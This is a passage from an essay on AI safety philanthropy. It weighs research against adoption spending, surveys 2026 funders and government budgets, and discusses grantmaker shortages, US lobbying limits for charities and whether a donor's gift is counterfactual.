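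It might well cost more than that. Suppose people have already spent $900 million on research and $100 million on adoption, and that a 1% increase in research spending raises the chance of a solution by 0.1 points, while a 1% increase in adoption spending raises the chance of adoption by the same amount. Another $1 million for research increases its total by 0.11%, which adds 0.011 points to the chance of a solution and about 0.006 to the chance of success. Spending that $1 million on adoption instead increases its total by 1%, which adds 0.1 points to the chance of adoption and 0.02 to the chance of success. Adoption therefore adds more than three times as much to the chance of success per dollar, although a one-point increase in the chance of adoption adds less than a one-point increase in the chance of a solution.

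Progress on either research or adoption makes progress on the other more valuable. If researchers had an 80% chance of finding a solution rather than 20%, raising the chance that companies adopt it by one percentage point would add 0.8 points to the chance of success instead of 0.2. A donor who is optimistic about research therefore has a strong reason to fund work on laws and standards that would get companies to use the solution.

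The routes are only partly complements, though. A cheaper solution is easier to adopt, so some research raises both chances. And a permanent worldwide halt would prevent the catastrophe without any technical solution. An independent 5% chance of such a halt would raise the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe from 10% to 14.5% (1 − 0.9 × 0.95). Better research would then make the halt slightly less valuable, because the world would more often be safe without it.

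### Who pays now

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* quotes an estimate that total AI safety spending was about $9 million in 2017. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone.

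Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. A year earlier, when he was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, Irving called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time" (Tech.eu, *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI*, 2025). The grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's entire first round. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, will receive over $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, will receive $68 million over three.

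Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 philanthropic funders. Their expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 total of roughly $570 million. The table shows the six largest.

| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Main interests within AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Technical research, security, field-building and policy |
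| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Safety of AI models, defence against cyber and biological attacks, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Advises large donors and runs its own funds |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | Misuse of AI, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | Safety and governance in Europe and Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Wide range, including efforts to restrict AI |

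These figures are rough, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives it to another. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated $350 million from Longview, by doubling a half-year figure, and $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Longview estimate has since fallen to $200 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimate has more than doubled. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also a guess, based on its plan to give $1 billion to all causes and on about $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. The foundation had not published a list of those grants by November.

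It's hard to divide the money by route. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving says its technical safety team made over $140 million in grants in 2025. That is about 40% of the $351 million, and the rest is for security and field-building. That total has no category for policy. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a historical survey of the field, finds that money for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, but there is no equally clear figure for 2026.

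Governments spend much less than the largest philanthropist. The British ministry responsible for the AI Security Institute gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). The government later promised the institute an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), which was included in the Budget (ITPro, *Autumn Budget 2026*, 2026). Spread evenly over three years, this would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. The institute uses much of its money to test AI models, so not all of it should count as alignment research. The equivalent American agency gets only $10 million a year, according to an opinion column in Mint (*AI oversight*).

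Companies' contributions to outside research look small by comparison. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, according to a British government announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Amazon's cloud business supplied £5 million in computing credits. A joint fund set up in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists had just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

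But companies spend most of their safety money on their own staff and computers, and the total may be very large. A company that employed 200 safety researchers at $1 million each per year, including the chips they use, would spend $200 million a year. Any such estimate depends on what counts as safety, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2024 to 2026 total about $1.5 billion. If 40% of that, or $600 million, pays for technical research, and a solution could cost anywhere from $10 million to $1 trillion, the next $1 million would raise the chance of a solution by about 0.02 percentage points. If a solution has a 50% chance of being adopted and would remove a 10% risk of extinction, that $1 million would lower the risk by about 0.001 percentage points. This is several hundred times the reduction needed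 to match the best ordinary charities, counting only benefits to people now alive.

The result deserves limited weight because it comes from a formula for people who know almost nothing. Company spending would reduce it, and applying Karnofsky's rule would reduce it further. But it shows that a huge fall in marginal value since 2010 doesn't necessarily make AI safety a bad cause. The fall may only make technical research a less obvious choice within that cause.

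### What companies leave to others

AI companies have commercial reasons to fund reliability research, as Critch pointed out, so charitable money for it partly replaces theirs. They have much less reason to pay for research that could embarrass them, delay their products or help a regulator stop them.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, has announced a prize of $5–20 million for getting leading AI laboratories to inspect one another's security under independent supervision. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main backer, has promised at least $5 million of it. The prize would be unnecessary if the laboratories already had enough reason to arrange such inspections.

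A company is also unlikely to pay for a campaign to shut it down. Companies support some regulation, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, but they prefer rules they find acceptable. An organisation that takes their money may avoid proposing stricter ones, or the public may suspect that it does. The Astralis Foundation therefore accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it donates its shares to a malaria charity so that it won't profit from the policies it supports.

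Several companies support the Alignment Project, which pays for theory that may never improve a product. But the sums are small, and a company can stop giving whenever its priorities change.

The same problem may arise with the personal fortunes that AI companies have created. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, before its shares began trading publicly, their pledges were worth about $38 billion. If they gave 2% of this to AI safety each year, the field would receive $760 million a year. The pledges aren't legally binding, and the sum depends on the share price. Critics expect people who made their money at Anthropic to favour technical research, which many of them do or admire, over campaigns against companies like theirs. A donor who accepts this prediction has some reason to leave technical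 research to them.

### Is money the scarce thing?

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work and that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". Before 2026, its technical safety team had tripled its staff, and its grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million within a year. The grantmaker who reported this thought that the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, worthwhile projects had been going without money because nobody had time to assess them. However, the people who chose the grants also judged how good they were, so the evidence isn't independent.

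One estimate from early 2026 is that 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious assessments of AI safety grants. To give away $1.85 billion a year, 60 people would each have to place about $31 million. Coefficient Giving has responded by shortening its investigations. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The funder took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Quick decisions mean good projects wait less, but they leave less time to ask whether the research could make AI more powerful.

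Another solution is to let more people make decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000–500,000 each to make quick grants. A shortage of management badly hurt its larger 2026 round. The chief executive of the organisation that runs the round admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some projects its evaluators recommended were not put forward for funding.

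Extra money buys less when suitable researchers are scarce. Suppose 500 researchers each earn $200,000 a year, and employers raise everyone's pay by 20% to attract 25 more. The raises cost $20 million a year and the new researchers' salaries cost $6 million, so each new researcher costs over $1 million a year. Each would cost much less if employers could hire them without raising everyone's pay, which is one argument for training more researchers.

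New staff may also be less productive than the founders. In an early LessWrong discussion of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one participant estimated that a two-year postdoctoral researcher would cost $200,000. He guessed that one hire in every two or three would do work comparable to that of the institute's good existing researchers, which implies $400,000–600,000 for each success. A member of the institute added that it was especially short of unrestricted money, so to survive it had to apply for academic grants and do less relevant research to satisfy them. An institute with a large budget can therefore still lack money for its most useful work.

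Computing power is easier to buy. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to ask for larger computing budgets, and the Alignment Project offers researchers cloud computing along with their grants. A laboratory that could do valuable experiments but can't afford to rent the chips is short of money. Money can't always buy access to unreleased models, because a company can refuse it at any price. The UK's AI Security Institute has priority access to leading models, so it may be able to carry out some projects that a richer charity couldn't.

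Small projects can be short of money even in a rich field. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on the shutdown problem and other ways to keep AI systems open to correction. In its first round, it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. That is less than a thousandth of the grant to Resolution, though many of the applicants it turned down may have had weak proposals. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects for years, announced in August 2026 that it was closing. Its successor expects to give about $4 million this year.

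Fast growth also carries the risk that funding will suddenly disappear. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, sharply increased the money available for AI safety. People left their jobs to start new organisations, but within months the exchange collapsed and the money was gone. A donor who keeps some money in reserve could support good teams if this happened again. But Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more today than in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use a larger budget well.

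### How US law limits lobbying

Much of the philanthropic money comes from American foundations and donors, so American tax law affects what it can achieve. Most charities are registered under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and donors can deduct gifts to them from their taxable income. These charities may not support or oppose candidates for office, and they may lobby on legislation only within limits.

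A public charity can choose a fixed limit on lobbying based on its spending. The limit is 20% of its first $500,000, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. A charity with a budget of $8 million, like MIRI's for 2026, could spend $550,000 a year on lobbying. No more than a quarter of that could go towards urging the public to contact their representatives. If a charity doesn't choose the fixed limit, it falls under a vaguer rule that lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of its activities.

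The limits leave room for a good deal of policy work. Asking a senator to vote for a particular bill counts as lobbying, but a study of how to track AI chips or a book about the danger of superintelligence generally doesn't. Because the limit is fixed, the largest charities can spend the smallest share of their budgets on lobbying. For one that spends $50 million a year, that share is only 2%.

Private foundations face stricter rules. In practice they can't fund lobbying directly, because they would owe a heavy penalty tax on any money they spend on it or set aside for it. They can still give general support to a public charity that lobbies within its own limit. These rules apply to Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Coefficient Giving's money.

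Organisations registered under section 501(c)(4) can lobby as much as they like, but donors can't deduct gifts to them. Suppose a deduction saves a donor 35 cents on the dollar. A donor willing to give up $65,000 could then give $100,000 to a research charity or $65,000 to a lobbying organisation. Each dollar spent on lobbying would have to do 54% more good than a dollar spent on research for lobbying to be the better choice.

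That is a modest handicap if money is much scarcer there. One writer, who was starting an advisory service for donors interested in neglected work, argued in 2026 that charitable research was "flush with money" while lobbying groups were badly short of it. She therefore urged individuals to stop donating to technical safety research and support lobbying instead. Her work gave her an interest in this conclusion, but the legal reason for it is sound, since individuals can fund work that even a much richer foundation legally can't.

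The scarcity of money for lobbying is a better reason for a small donor to support it than the claim that policy matters more than research. But the donor still has to find a group that can affect a law, and the scarcity isn't evidence that such a group exists.

### Would somebody else have paid?

Even an excellent project may not need a particular donor's money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to one safety laboratory from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. If those funders would cover whatever the laboratory needs, a $10,000 gift from another donor would mostly reduce the amount they have to give.

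Such a gift isn't necessarily wasted, because the large funder can spend the money on something else. Suppose a project does twice as much good per dollar as the large funder's next best grant, and there's a 70% chance that the funder would have paid for it anyway. If a dollar spent on the next best grant is worth 1, a dollar donated to the project is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. But if the funder lacks the staff to find another grant soon, the money it saves may sit unused, and the donated dollar is then worth little more than 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the time being. A shortage of grantmakers therefore makes it more important for small donors to avoid projects that the large funders already like.

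More than half the philanthropic money expected in 2026 comes through Coefficient Giving, which is trying to attract other donors. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes in 2025. Separate funders can share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Good Ventures, is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants.

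Small donors can learn more from what a large funder refuses to support. By early 2025 Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many right-leaning US think tanks, research on whether digital minds can suffer, and organisations linked to LessWrong, such as MIRI. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety, because Good Ventures is badly placed to fund them.

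But a funding gap can close without warning. After Good Ventures stopped funding organisations like MIRI, Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million. A donor who had stepped in because MIRI lost its former funder might still have helped it through a difficult period, but could no longer assume that no large donor would fund it.

Early grants are probably the hardest to replace. *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising appeal by Manifund, describes how four people who give away money on its behalf provided $143,000 in August 2023 to start a research group called Timaeus. The group grew and later joined Resolution. Manifund chose this example because it turned out well, so it is weak evidence about the typical small grant. Resolution might have received its $160 million without Timaeus. Still, large funders often prefer teams that already have some results, and teams need earlier funding to produce them.

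Outsiders have trouble finding out which projects are in that position. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which proposes a shared database of projects and funders, says outsiders can't tell whether a project is fully funded or will close without another $30,000. A donor can at least ask the team what it would do with the money, who else is considering the proposal, and what it would cut if nobody else paid. Coefficient Giving says it will keep refusing many good proposals, so a rejection by a large funder doesn't prove that a project is weak.

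After Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, one donor published reasoning that combined these considerations. The donor had never given to MIRI and was still not convinced that its research agenda was right. Two or three years earlier, building an academic field had seemed more urgent to the donor than MIRI's abstract work. Others had since begun building that field, and it needed researchers more than money. MIRI, by contrast, had people it could hire but had just missed its fundraising target. The donor guessed that this made MIRI's appeal relative to other technical safety work 5 to 20 times greater for someone deciding where to give than for someone deciding where to work.

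The donor also expected growing demand for safety in everyday AI products to draw money towards short-term problems, so charitable money could do more good by funding theory that companies had no use for yet. MIRI's work was becoming a smaller share of the field, which gave a donor who wanted a variety of approaches more reason to fund it. The post also said the donation could be a mistake, because MIRI might hire people who would otherwise have done more important research, or a training organisation might have used the money better.

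The reasoning was careful, but later events exposed two weaknesses. Open Philanthropy made MIRI a much larger second grant within about a year, so the shortage of money was partly temporary. MIRI's main research programme also later failed. The shortage had made the donation more likely to change what MIRI did, but it could not make the research succeed.
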